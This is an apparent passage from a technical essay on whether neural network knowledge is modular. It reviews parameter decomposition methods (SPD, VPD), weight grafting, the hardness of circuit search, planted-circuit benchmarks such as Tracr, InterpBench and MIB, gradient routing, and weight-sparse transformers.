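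Congruity alone can't show whether a network is modular. It wouldn't distinguish the plain toy network from the rotated one, because a linear map converts the activations of one exactly into those of the other, yet only the plain network has unit-level modularity. Congruity could be more useful for studying modularity at the level of subspaces. If researchers had established that a small model had separable parts for two skills, high congruity with a larger model would be a reason to look for similar parts there.

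### When a theory is only approximately true

Interchange interventions come close to directly testing for the common cause that Davies's criterion for tacit knowledge requires. If a speaker of Evans's language has a single state for "a", the name for John, swapping it for the state for "b" should change how the speaker understands all ten sentences about John. If the speaker had instead learned the sentences as a list, changing all ten would take ten separate swaps.

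Davies argued in his 1989 article that neural networks don't strictly meet this standard. Each unit and connection contributes to many transitions from input to output, so at that level the networks depart from modularity. A description of a network as having separate axioms would then be only approximately true. For instance, the ten sentences about John might have ten causes that overlap heavily but aren't identical.

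An interchange intervention accuracy of 95% would be consistent with this picture, but also with a network that has the algorithm and sometimes makes a mistake. Geiger and colleagues discuss a network that follows the two-variable algorithm except for one pair of different objects, which it treats as matching. A more complicated algorithm that includes the exception would describe the network perfectly, but they suggest that the simpler one may still be the better explanation, because it lets us explain the wrong answer by saying that the network misrepresented the pair. On this view, an approximate match isn't necessarily a failure. We would have to check whether the exceptions are isolated mistakes or signs of a different mechanism.

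In reply to Davies, Budding argues that certain features of the transformer's design allow language models to meet his criterion in full. She divides the criterion into three requirements. We must be able to describe the network's states in terms of what they mean (semantic description), inputs with something in common must share a corresponding internal state (syntactic structure), and that shared state must produce its effects in the same way each time (causal systematicity).

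The design could help with shared states because a transformer's first layer converts each token into the same list of numbers wherever it appears, apart from any information about its position. Every sentence that contains "France" therefore starts with something in common. But later layers mix in information from the surrounding words, so these sentences may not share a cause in those layers.

Budding's evidence that models meet the criterion comes from fact-editing experiments by Meng and colleagues. After an edit that changed the Eiffel Tower's location to Berlin in a model, the model's text mentioned passing the Brandenburg Gate on the way to the tower. Davies's revision test is meant to detect this kind of result. Budding calls the evidence convincing but preliminary. "Convincing" seems too strong, because some edits failed to carry over to other wordings and an edit may only override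 the original fact.

A swap between two unedited runs would be better evidence, because both values would come from the model itself. Researchers could look for a subspace that carries the Eiffel Tower's location, replace its contents with those from a run about the Colosseum, and ask the model about the tower's city, country, local language and nearest river. If the subspace is a common cause, all four answers should change, even for questions that were not used to find the subspace. Deleting the subspace should also remove all four answers.

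## What direct access to the weights adds

A researcher who has a network's weights can compute its output for any input and run any intervention on it. They don't need to infer the weights from behaviour, so the symmetries that limit such inferences no longer matter. But each layer's weights are a table of numbers, with no marks to show where one piece of knowledge ends and another begins.

Ablation and patching already require access to the network, but they remove or replace activations. Other methods look for the network's parts in its weights.

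### Clusters and masks

In 2021, Daniel Filan and colleagues treated networks as graphs, with neurons as nodes and the absolute values of the weights as connection strengths. They used a clustering algorithm to divide the neurons into groups with strong connections inside each group and weak ones between groups. Trained networks were typically easier to divide this way than untrained ones, and often easier than networks with the same weights shuffled, so training often creates some structure of this kind.

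The clusters are hard to interpret, partly because they depend on features of the weights that don't affect behaviour. For example, rescaling a ReLU unit leaves the function unchanged but alters the strength of the unit's connections to the layers on either side. Clustering can also miss separable knowledge. In the plain toy network that copies two inputs, each input forms its own cluster with one hidden unit and one output. In the rotated version, every connection has the same strength, so the graph has no clusters, although each input still has its own direction.

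Róbert Csordás, Sjoerd van Steenkiste and Jürgen Schmidhuber (2021) started from the subtasks a network performs. They froze a trained network and learned a mask for one subtask that kept as few weights as possible while preserving performance on it. These masks remove individual weights, whereas the masks for single facts described earlier switch off neurons and attention heads. Comparing the masks for two subtasks showed whether they used the same weights.

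They found that networks often used different weights for different functions, but also tended to use different weights for the same function. For example, networks trained to add two separate pairs of numbers largely learned addition twice. In Davies's terms, there were two causes where one would have been enough. Masking individual weights has the same limitation as clustering, though, because one weight may contribute to several functions and a mask has to keep or remove the whole weight.

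### Writing the weights as a sum

Parameter decomposition writes a network's weights as a sum of several sets of weights, each meant to do one job, so a single weight can be shared between sets. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues introduced the approach in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (January 2025). They imagine a network that stores the fact that the sky is blue using neurons scattered over several layers. They argue that one set of weights could still carry this fact, and that subtracting it would affect the network's output only on inputs that require the fact.

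In the rotated toy network, for example, the weights into the first hidden unit are (0.71, −0.71), and those into the second are (0.71, 0.71). The table shows two ways of writing these weights as a sum.

| | Divided by input | Divided by unit |
|---|---|---|
| First part | (0.71, 0) and (0.71, 0) | (0.71, −0.71) and (0, 0) |
| Second part | (0, −0.71) and (0, 0.71) | (0, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) |
| Parts needed when the inputs are (4, 0) | 1 | 2 |
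| Parts needed when the inputs are (4, 2) | 2 | 2 |

Both divisions add up to the original weights, so the weights alone give no reason to prefer either. But if only one input is active at a time, the division by input is preferable because the network needs one part instead of two. This division also separates the network's two skills. If both inputs are always active, the number of parts needed gives no reason to prefer it. The method therefore depends on the data as well as the weights, and works best when different inputs need different parts.

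Each part in the table is a rank-one matrix, so it can be written as uvᵀ for two lists of numbers, u and v. It measures how far the incoming activations point along v and adds that much of u to the output. The part for the first input has v = (1, 0) and u = (0.71, 0.71), so it adds 0.71 times the first input to each hidden unit.

### From gradients to random ablation

The 2025 method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), split a network's weights into parts. It trained the parts to add up to the original weights and to be as simple as possible, with as few as possible needed for each input. It used gradients to estimate each part's importance, kept the k most important parts, and trained them to reproduce the network's output. But each part took up as much memory as the whole network, the researcher had to guess k, and estimates based on gradients can be poor.

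*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, June 2025) replaced this with a method called SPD, which divides each weight matrix into rank-one "subcomponents" that researchers can later group into larger parts. Small auxiliary networks predict how important each subcomponent is for each input, on a scale from 0 to 1. SPD then multiplies each subcomponent by a random number between its predicted importance and 1. A subcomponent with importance 1 is therefore unchanged, while one with importance 0 may keep any fraction of its strength. Training adjusts the subcomponents and the predictions so that the output stays the same after these random ablations, and a penalty pushes the importance values towards 0.

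Bushnaq and colleagues tested SPD on small networks. One network compresses five inputs, few of them active at once, into two hidden units and is trained to reconstruct them. The correct decomposition has one part for each input, and SPD found those five parts almost exactly. It did equally well with 40 inputs and ten hidden units. APD had also found such parts, but they were about 10% too small.

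The researchers then added a layer that passes the hidden activations along unchanged. In the two-unit version, SPD split this layer into two subcomponents, the fewest that can add up to it, and nearly every input needed both.

Another network had to compute 100 functions with 50 neurons. Each function used several neurons and each neuron contributed to several functions, so a search for dedicated neurons would have found none. SPD split the neurons' input weights into 100 subcomponents, one for each function. It split their output weights into 50 subcomponents that were active together, which the researchers interpret as one undivided block. APD had split the same output weights into about 100 parts, roughly one for each function.

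Bushnaq and colleagues think SPD is right and that APD's result came from a bad choice of k. Their main reason is that SPD's parts reproduce the original computation more cleanly. This is plausible, but they didn't know the correct answer for the output weights in advance, so the comparison doesn't test whether SPD can recover a known structure.

### Letting an adversary choose what to remove

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to a language model with 67 million weights. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), has four requirements. The parts must add up to the original weights. Each part should be simple, and each input should need as few parts as possible. Any set of parts that includes the important ones should give the same output as the full network, which they call mechanistic faithfulness.

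The third requirement is much stricter than asking whether the important parts are enough on their own. A decomposition could invent a separate part for every training example, designed to give the network's output for that example, and add one more part to make the sum correct. If we kept only the part for the current example, the output would be perfect, but we would have learned nothing about the network. If we also left in some of the other parts, they would spoil the output.

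Random ablation may miss such problems. Suppose 100 supposedly unimportant parts each affect an answer's score, half by 0.1 and half by −0.1. Their effects cancel, so removing all of them changes nothing. Multiplying each by a random number between 0 and 1 typically shifts the score by about 0.3, but removing only the negative parts shifts it by 5. During training, VPD uses an optimiser to search for harmful combinations like this one, and adjusts the parts and importance values to withstand them.

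An unrestricted adversary would be too strict a test, because the 100 small effects could be harmless noise from parts that the network isn't really using. In the main evaluation, the adversary therefore has to use the same ablations on a whole batch of texts, which makes it harder to exploit noise in any one text. Bushnaq and colleagues say they don't know how much robustness a good decomposition needs.

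### A small language model in ten thousand parts

VPD divided 24 weight matrices in the language model into 9,972 active subcomponents. On average, 205 of them, or 2.1%, had any importance at a given token. The original model had a prediction loss of 2.71. Randomly ablating the unimportant subcomponents raised this to 2.84, and keeping only the important ones raised it to 2.94. The original model had reached that loss after about 12% of its training, so the 0.23 increase represents a lot of what it had learned.

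The adversary's search for harmful ablations revealed a more serious weakness. The divergence from the original model's predictions was 0.83 after 20 search steps, 3.84 after 80 and 40.2 after 320. The search therefore found combinations of supposedly unimportant parts that are important, even though it had to use the same combination on many texts.

Bushnaq and colleagues also compared VPD with transcoders, which are separate networks trained to imitate MLPs using a few active features at a time. With each method's usual training, VPD gave better predictions for a given number of active parts. This general advantage disappeared when they trained transcoders to match the model's final output, as VPD does. But VPD's results depended less on whether errors from earlier layers could carry forward. When each layer received the original model's activations, the best of the transcoders trained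 to match the final output raised the loss by 0.18, compared with at least 0.32 for VPD. When errors could carry forward, transcoders trained on the original activations raised it by about 2.9 to 3.5, while VPD raised it by no more than 0.42.

Different runs of VPD don't find the same parts. The researchers matched each subcomponent with the most similar one from another run and measured their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. It averaged 0.52 for the directions subcomponents read from and 0.48 for those they write to, compared with about 0.13 before training. Conventionally trained transcoders scored up to 0.81. The researchers suggest that a network may have many equally good decompositions. This wouldn't be a problem for questions about modularity if the decompositions gave the same results about what can be removed, but the comparison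 doesn't test this.

The parts were often easier to interpret than the model's built-in units. Each attention layer in the model has six heads. Each head determines how much information to take from earlier tokens by matching a "query" from the current token with "keys" from the earlier ones. In the second attention layer, one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent are active on almost every token and together direct attention to recent tokens. Removing the query subcomponent greatly reduced this attention in all the heads where it had been strong, while removing any other query subcomponent had no noticeable effect. The behaviour is therefore distributed across heads but depends on a separable part of the weights.

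VPD can also show when a circuit is too small. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. The researchers searched for subcomponents sufficient for this prediction and found only six, which raised the probability to 0.895. But removing an adversarially chosen set of the other subcomponents lowered it to less than 0.0005. When the search took such ablations into account, it kept 150 subcomponents, and the probability then fell only to 0.443. The original six can produce the answer but leave out many others that affect it. Bushnaq and colleagues think many earlier circuit studies have the same problem, because they only tested whether the chosen components were sufficient.

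Finally, the researchers edited the model by hand. They found six subcomponents in one matrix that responded to the first characters of emoticons, such as the colon in ":)". They changed the output of one subcomponent so that the model would complete emoticons with "o", for a surprised face. The edit worked, but standard fine-tuning on 947 examples achieved the same effect with less damage to other predictions. Fine-tuning on only ten examples damaged predictions on the surrounding text less than the manual edit did, but damaged predictions on text in general more.

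Bushnaq and colleagues chose emoticons because the model seemed to have parts dedicated to them, so we can't infer from the result how common such parts are. As with edits to facts, the result also shows only that the subcomponent can control the answer. The limited side effects are better evidence for modularity, because they suggest the subcomponent responds to little else.

### Could the method find that knowledge is distributed?

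Bushnaq and colleagues assume that a typical network doesn't use all its mechanisms equally on every input. Otherwise, they argue, it wouldn't be modular and "simply couldn't be decomposed into separable functional units".

This seems wrong, because a part can be separable even if the network always uses it. If both inputs to the plain toy network are always active, it needs both hidden units every time. But deleting one unit still removes one output and leaves the other intact. The network is still modular, but the method no longer gives us a reason to choose that division over another. VPD can also find parts that are almost always active, as it did for attention to recent tokens.

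The method can give a result close to "distributed". If a layer had no separable parts, we would expect every subcomponent to be important on every input. SPD found roughly this for the layer that passes its activations along and for the output weights of the network with 50 neurons. In the language model, only about 2% of the subcomponents were important at a typical token, which is strong evidence against the extreme view that everything depends on everything else.

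But this answer would depend on the data. If two inputs always occurred together, the method might find an undivided block even though a researcher could separate them by deleting the right direction. The method can also err the other way, because its training rewards using few parts and allows some loss of accuracy in return. If a small share of the model's knowledge were thoroughly distributed, VPD might leave it out instead of marking hundreds more subcomponents as important. The increase in loss from 2.71 to 2.94 is large enough that a good deal of such knowledge could be missing.

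The simplicity requirement also affects how many parts a method finds. Suppose a hidden unit receives 3 times one input plus 5 times another, and the two inputs are never active together. We could describe its incoming weights as one part, (3, 5), or as two parts, (3, 0) and (0, 5). Either way, only one part is in use at a time, so counting the parts in use can't distinguish the two descriptions.

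VPD settles this by adding a penalty for parts that are important on many tokens. If a part is fully important on n tokens, the penalty is proportional to n × log₂(1 + n). Suppose each input is active on a different set of 250 tokens. A single part that handles both inputs is important on 500 tokens, so its penalty is proportional to 500 × log₂(501), or about 4,480. Two separate parts have a total penalty proportional to 2 × 250 × log₂(251), or about 3,990, so the penalty favors separating them.

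The penalty can therefore determine whether a mechanism appears to have one part with two jobs or two parts with one job each. This doesn't mean the penalty creates the modularity, since we can remove (3, 0) without changing the network's response to the second input, and VPD tests its other parts for this property too. The penalty has more influence over how many parts there seem to be and whether several behaviours appear to have a common cause.

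The strength of the pressure to use few parts matters too. When it was too strong, SPD also divided the output weights of the network with 50 neurons into about 100 parts, and its reconstruction got worse. Bushnaq and colleagues later found that preventing the method from multiplying subcomponents by negative numbers removed most of this false splitting. That is reassuring about this particular error, but the researchers could recognize the error only because the network was small enough for them to have a good idea of the right answer.

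### Decomposing only what is needed

Decomposing a whole model takes a lot of compute, and often we want to know about only one skill. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, July 2026) adapts the method to a chosen set of target texts. The adapted method decomposes only the mechanisms the model uses on those texts and puts everything else into a catch-all part. Training also includes ordinary text, so that the parts the method finds interfere as little as possible with the model's other abilities.

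They first looked for the same language model's knowledge of CSS, a language for styling web pages. This took about 7% of the computation needed for the full decomposition and produced 1,638 subcomponents. A model made only of these was fairly close to the original on CSS, with a divergence of about 0.6. On every other language tested, including English and Python, the divergence was at least 2.

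These subcomponents contain most of what the model needs for CSS, but they aren't a CSS module. Many are also active on other text, so Vigouroux and Sharkey couldn't remove all of them without causing wider damage. They did find some parts dedicated to CSS, including one that responds to indentation in CSS but not in Python. Removing such parts one at a time made the model's predictions worse on CSS but didn't change its predictions on the other languages. The model's knowledge of CSS therefore seems to be partly modular.

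A narrower test used a larger model, with 85 million weights outside its word tables, and two common lines of Python code, "import numpy as np" and "import pandas as pd". Removing the subcomponents specific to one line stopped the model from completing that line and had almost no effect on how it handled general text. When the decomposition was trained on the two prompts alone, removing the resulting subcomponents did much more damage elsewhere.

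Vigouroux and Sharkey then swapped the outputs of subcomponents for the two lines without changing their inputs. The model now completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np". Its predictions hardly changed on most other text, including places where it had predicted "np" or "pd" for other reasons. This is a better test of revision than most factual edits, because the new output came from the model's own weights and the decomposition had not been trained to make swaps work. But a memorised line of code is an easy case, and the swap doesn't test whether the model's other knowledge about numpy and pandas would change too.

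The number of parts also depends on the target. On the smaller language model, the decomposition for these two prompts found 77 subcomponents, whereas the full decomposition uses 1,708 for the same prompts. One reason is that the method may combine mechanisms that are always active together on the target texts, so we can't treat 77 as the number of separate mechanisms behind the two completions.

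Backup mechanisms are another problem. Vigouroux and Sharkey trained a small network to copy a number in two attention layers, either of which could do the job alone. Their method missed many of the duplicated parts because it looks for the smallest set of parts that reproduces the output. They also found preliminary signs that the CSS decomposition had missed some backups. Someone trying to erase a skill could therefore remove every part the method found and still leave a working copy.

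### Grafting weights into an older model

Researchers can compare a model's weights before and after it learns new facts. Nief, Reber and colleagues did this in *Dynamic Weight Grafting* (2025) with four models, including GPT-2 XL and versions of Llama 3 and Gemma. They fine-tuned each model on 1,000 invented film records, which included who starred with whom. They then ran the original model on a sentence about one of the actors, but switched to the fine-tuned weights for certain tokens.

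In causal tracing, a restored activation may only be passing on information from earlier layers. Grafting avoids this problem by leaving the earlier activations in place and changing the weights that process them.

Using the fine-tuned weights only on the first actor's name and the last token before the answer restored nearly all of the fine-tuned model's performance. Using them on all the other tokens instead restored almost none of it. The researchers counted an answer as correct if it was among the model's five most likely next tokens. In some cases, one of the two places was enough. Nief and colleagues conclude that a model can add the new information when it processes the name (enrichment) or retrieve it just before answering (recall).

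To find the weights responsible for recall, one study used the fact that a model trained on "A starred with B" often doesn't learn that B starred with A. It fine-tuned one model on both directions and another on only one, so both learned the task but only the first learned the reversed facts. It then replaced some of the second model's weights with the first's while the second processed the last token. In Gemma and Llama, replacing the MLPs and the matrix that produces attention's output improved recall nearly as much as replacing the MLPs and all the attention weights. The new facts therefore seem to affect recall mainly through the MLPs and that matrix.

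These experiments show fairly well where the model retrieves new facts, but not where it stores each one. Each graft transferred what the model had learned from all the records at once, so the weights that store one fact could overlap completely with those that store another. Grafting either place alone also worked, which suggests that the model has more than one route to a fact. Training Gemma on Wikipedia articles about recent films produced the same general pattern, although each route was weaker on its own.

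### Why full access doesn't make the search easy

Finding the best circuit can be impractical even when every weight is known. A network's 100 hidden units, for example, have about 10³⁰ possible subsets, far too many to test individually. Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham (2025) proved that, under standard assumptions in computer science, no method can always avoid an impractically long search for many versions of the problem.

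One version of the problem is to find the smallest circuit that gives the same answer as the full network on a particular input. We can easily check a candidate by running it, but finding the smallest one is NP-hard. If P ≠ NP, as is widely conjectured, no algorithm can solve every case in a reasonable time as networks grow. If the circuit has to match the network on every input, even checking a candidate can be impractical, since 100 yes-or-no inputs have about 10³⁰ combinations. Adolfi and colleagues proved that many of these problems remain hard even if we accept an approximate answer or consider only networks with few layers.

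These results concern the hardest cases among multilayer perceptrons. Trained networks may be much easier to analyze, and methods such as ACDC and VPD can still find useful parts. But access to all the weights doesn't guarantee that these methods will find the best answer.

Some less ambitious questions can be answered efficiently. For a single input, we can look for a circuit that works and contains at least one unit it needs. If we remove 1,000 units in a fixed order, and the network fails once all of them are gone, some removal must change its answer from right to wrong. We can find such a removal in about ten tests by repeatedly halving the range to search. The units left just before that removal form a working circuit, and removing the next unit breaks it. Other units in the circuit may be unnecessary, and the result depends on the order of removal, as it does with ACDC.

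## Tests on networks whose structure is known

Bushnaq and colleagues could catch some of their method's mistakes on toy networks because they knew roughly which parts to expect. Nobody knows this for a language model. If two methods disagree about whether a model's knowledge of chemistry is modular, researchers can compare the methods' predictions about deletions, but they can't check either method against the correct answer. To score a method directly, they need a network whose structure they already know.

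Knowing what task a network performs isn't enough to know its structure. In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied a simple language of nested brackets, where the correct output is easy to determine. They mathematically described the whole set of transformers that solve the task, and concluded that inspecting single attention heads or weight matrices can be misleading about how a particular transformer solves it. Researchers have therefore tried to control the structure itself by compiling a program into weights, training a network to follow a program, or limiting which weights learn from which data.

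### Compiling a program into weights

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns short programs into transformers. One program calculates what fraction of the letters up to each position in a string are "x". For "xacx", the answers are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. The program first marks each "x" with a 1 and every other letter with a 0, then averages the marks up to each position.

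Tracr builds a graph of the program's steps and works out which values each step can produce. It turns steps that treat each position separately, such as the marking, into MLPs, and steps that combine positions, such as the averaging, into attention heads. It then arranges these pieces in layers, gives every variable its own directions in the residual stream, and writes out the weights. The transformer for the "x" program has a residual stream with 14 dimensions, of which 12 hold the input, one holds the marks and one holds the fraction. Its structure is modular even at the level of units, and a method that located the marks anywhere other than in their own dimension would be wrong.

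Compiled transformers don't look much like trained ones, since most of their weights and activations are zero. To make some of them more realistic, Lindner and colleagues compressed the residual stream into fewer dimensions. They trained a single compression matrix and kept all the other weights fixed. The compressed transformers dropped unnecessary features and stored the less important ones in overlapping directions, which is called superposition.

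### Training a network to follow a program

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) wanted to build networks with known circuits and realistic weights for *InterpBench*. They started from interchange intervention training (IIT), which Geiger and others introduced in 2022. In IIT, the researcher assigns each step of a program to a component of the network, then trains the network until interchange interventions on it give the same outputs as those on the program. This is roughly distributed alignment search (DAS) in reverse, because the map between program and network stays fixed while the network changes.

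A network can pass IIT's test even if components that are supposed to do nothing affect its output. Suppose the program computes 3x + 2, and the network adds up three components, a, b and c. We assign the whole calculation to a, but training also leaves b = x and c = −x. For x = 4, the network correctly returns 14 + 4 − 4 = 14. Swapping in a's value from a run with x = 1 gives 5 + 4 − 4 = 5, which matches the program's output for x = 1, so the network passes. But swapping in b's value from that run instead gives 14 + 1 − 4 = 11, when the output should have stayed at 14.

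Gupta and colleagues found that networks trained with IIT had influential components outside the intended circuit. Their stricter version also swaps these components during training and penalises any change in the output. They trained their main networks until every swap in the validation data had the right effect. Swapping the components outside the circuit or replacing them with their averages then had little effect, but setting them to zero could still change the output. We would expect this if they supply a constant signal, like Yavuz's neurons for capital cities.

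InterpBench contains 86 of these networks, of which 85 implement small Tracr programs and one implements a simplified circuit for the task with Mary and John. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (Tan, Maynard and colleagues, 2026) compared the circuits and set aside 48 networks as duplicates of eight others, so the collection is less varied than its size suggests. The paper also tried to plant circuits for 30 more programs, but 21 of the resulting networks failed to reproduce their program's behaviour on new inputs.

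### How much of a planted circuit do searches recover?

Circuit searches usually rank a network's edges by importance. A standard score for such a ranking is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen edge from the true circuit ranks above a randomly chosen edge from outside it. A random ranking scores about 0.5, and a perfect one scores 1.

Earlier comparisons relied mostly on circuits that people had worked out by hand, and they found little difference between ACDC and subnetwork probing, a method that learns which parts of a network to keep. Gupta and colleagues compared the two on 16 InterpBench networks, whose circuits are known, and found that ACDC was clearly better (p ≈ 0.0004). They found no clear difference between ACDC and EAP-IG.

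Tan and colleagues later ran five standard methods on 16 networks, 15 of them from InterpBench. The table gives the median for each method. When measuring precision and recall, they let each method choose no more edges than the planted circuit had. Precision is the share of the chosen edges that belong to the planted circuit, and recall is the share of the planted circuit that the method found. EAP is a simpler version of EAP-IG.

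| Method | AUROC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.98 | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| EAP-IG | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| EAP | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Subnetwork probing, edges | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Subnetwork probing, nodes | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.36 |

The best methods missed over 40% of the circuit, even with an AUROC of 0.98. This can happen because true edges, the ones in the circuit, are rare. Suppose 15 of a network's 262 edges are in the circuit, which is about typical here. With an AUROC of 0.95, a true edge ranks below about 12 of the 247 false ones on average, so a list of the top 15 could easily contain more false edges than true ones.

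These networks also let us check whether a circuit that behaves like the model is likely to be the right one. Circuit-model distance (CMD) measures how far a circuit's preference for the correct answer departs from the full model's, averaged over circuits of many sizes, so 0 is the best score. In Tan and colleagues' tests, EAP and edge-level subnetwork probing were about equally good at finding the planted edges, with average precision of 0.49 and 0.51, but their CMD scores were 0.168 and 0.047. Subnetwork probing, which is trained to preserve behaviour, matched the model's behaviour much more closely but found little more of the planted circuit.

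### Benchmarks on ordinary language models

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) covers four ordinary language models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B, and four tasks: identifying the indirect object of a sentence, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions. Nobody knows the true circuits in these models, so the benchmark scores circuits by their behaviour. One score, circuit-model distance (CMD), is lower when a circuit behaves more like the full model. Random circuits had a CMD of about 0.7, while the best all-round method, a version of EAP-IG, scored between 0.00 and 0.22.

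Mueller and colleagues also included one network with a planted circuit for the Mary and John task. Another version of EAP-IG did best on it, with an AUROC of 0.81. Random rankings scored 0.44. Patching every edge individually scored only 0.28, even though it measures each edge's effect exactly instead of estimating it and had the best CMD of any method on the same task in GPT-2. One network isn't enough to show how often this happens, and the researchers used fewer examples for patching because it is slow. But the result suggests that a good CMD doesn't prove a circuit is correct. The effect of removing one edge also may not reliably predict the effect of removing many together.

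A public competition in 2025 added eight circuit-finding methods from three teams. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that it helped to combine the scores of several methods, or to discard edges whose effect changed sign between samples. No method won overall, because the ranking depended on the measure. The published results don't include a score for any of the new methods on the network with the planted circuit. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (January 2026) reports that relevance patching had a better CMD than the benchmark's original methods on three of five Llama tasks, and came second on the other two. These results show real gains in reproducing what models do, but they don't show whether the circuits are more accurate.

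The benchmark's other track tests whether methods can find the variables of a proposed algorithm. DAS did best among the original methods, while features from sparse autoencoders were no better than ordinary neurons. In the competition, adding nonlinear functions to the training of DAS raised its average accuracy at swapping a city's country in Llama from 58% to 70%. Arad and colleagues warn that such flexible methods might find variables that the model doesn't have. DAS averaged 54% on the variable for carrying a 1 in addition, which could mean either that Llama has no such variable or that DAS failed to find it.

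### Steering knowledge into chosen weights

Planted programs are tiny. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) instead trained networks on data in the usual way, except that they controlled which weights each example could change. Gradient routing multiplies gradient descent's weight updates by a mask that depends on the example. Text about viruses, for instance, might adjust only a few chosen neurons in certain layers.

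They first tried this on a network that compresses pictures of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and then redraws them. They routed the digits 0 to 4 to the first 16 numbers and 5 to 9 to the rest. To check the split, they trained a separate decoder that received only the last 16 numbers. It redrew 5 to 9 well but produced nearly the same image for every digit from 0 to 4. This separation doesn't happen automatically, since a network trained on only one of these groups can redraw the other quite accurately.

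The results for language were less clear. In a model with 700 million weights, the researchers routed 20 tokens related to virology to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the prediction loss by 1.69 nats on biology texts relevant to bioweapons, but by 1.94 nats on ordinary web text, so at that point the neurons were not a virology module in any useful sense. The researchers then briefly trained the damaged model on web text and on two of the biology texts, to see whether the knowledge would return. Most of the increase in loss disappeared for both kinds of text, leaving 0.18 nats on biology and 0.03 on web text. With an increase of 0.18 nats, the probability of the correct token is typically only about 17% lower, although Cloud and colleagues call these results striking.

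More encouragingly, the effect extended beyond the 20 chosen tokens. The increase on biology was 0.17 nats even with those tokens excluded. Cloud and colleagues suggest that once the chosen neurons are useful for a topic, the model also uses them for related text and is less likely to learn the same thing elsewhere. They call this absorption.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, improved the technique with selective gradient masking, which lets text on the target subject update only a reserved set of weights. For some of the other text, training sets the reserved weights to zero, so the rest of the network learns to work without them. They used this method to isolate biology in a model with 254 million weights trained on Wikipedia. At any given level of performance on other subjects, deleting the reserved weights removed more knowledge of biology than leaving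 the biology articles out of training did. One reason is that the labels were imperfect, and through absorption the reserved weights can also learn biology from text that wasn't labeled as biology. The method slowed learning of general knowledge by about 6%.

To test whether the knowledge was gone, they trained the model on biology again. It needed 92 million tokens to return to the normal level. A model that had learned biology and then gone through a standard unlearning procedure needed only 13 million. A model that had never seen articles on biology or neighbouring subjects also needed 92 million, so probably little of the knowledge was stored outside the reserved weights.

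A network can keep its knowledge of biology in a removable part if its training encourages this, even though biology articles share most of their vocabulary with other articles. This counts against the suggestion by Armstrong and colleagues that modules form only where the training data use different tokens. Ordinary training may still not produce a removable part for biology.

Setting aside part of a network for some knowledge doesn't guarantee that the knowledge stays there. Cloud and colleagues also tested a design with separate MLPs for children's stories that mention forests and for all other text. Deleting the forest MLPs removed the model's ability to predict forest stories only when every such story had been labelled. When some labels were missing, the other MLPs learned about forests too. Gradient routing worked better with partial labels. It also worked in a simple game, where the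 researchers trained one part of an agent to reach diamonds and another to reach ghosts. They could then steer the agent towards diamonds by using only the diamond part, even when as few as 1% of the targets had labels during training.

These networks would make good tests for discovery methods, since the researcher knows where the knowledge should be and could check whether a method finds it without being given the location. Cloud and colleagues started from the known location and deleted that part of the network or trained decoders on it, which is easier than finding the location without that information.

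### Networks with very few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code while forcing nearly all of the weights to be zero, but didn't plant any particular structure. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and zeroed the others. They gradually tightened this limit until only about 1 weight in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models. Each neuron could then read from and write to only a few places, which discouraged representations of a concept that were spread across many neurons.

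For each of 20 simple tasks, the researchers looked for the smallest circuit that could reach a set level of performance with every node outside it fixed at its average activation. On average, these circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with the same overall prediction loss. The circuit for closing quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it has 12 nodes and nine edges. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another records whether it is single or double, and an attention head copies that record to the end of the text.

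Researchers understood another circuit well enough to predict the model's mistakes. The circuit measures how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. A long list should therefore dilute the signal and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The full model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. This is better evidence than a faithfulness score, because the search for the circuit didn't use such examples.

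A small circuit isn't necessarily a module, though. The four main components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses only nine of them, so the components may serve other tasks too. Gao and colleagues say that some concepts, especially in harder tasks, are still spread across several nodes that also do other things. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in these models appear to be explainable one at a time, far more than in ordinary models.

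Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues think they are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. The researchers hope to use sparse models to study ordinary ones. In a preliminary experiment, they trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with maps that translate between their activations. They changed the sparse model's record of the quotation mark and applied the translated change to the ordinary model, which became much more likely to use a single quotation mark. As with edits to facts, controlling the answer doesn't show that the ordinary model has an equally compact circuit.

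### When there is no module to find

Gupta and colleagues call InterpBench a worst-case test, arguing that a method that fails on such small networks won't succeed on large ones. This seems reasonable in general, but their results suggest an exception.

The planted networks had unusually small gradients, perhaps because the researchers had trained them until every swap worked. Methods that rely on gradients, such as EAP, might therefore do better on ordinary networks. Other methods might do worse, since each InterpBench network has only one small circuit and a language model has a huge number. Bayat Makou and colleagues also note concerns that results on synthetic networks may not carry over to naturally trained ones.

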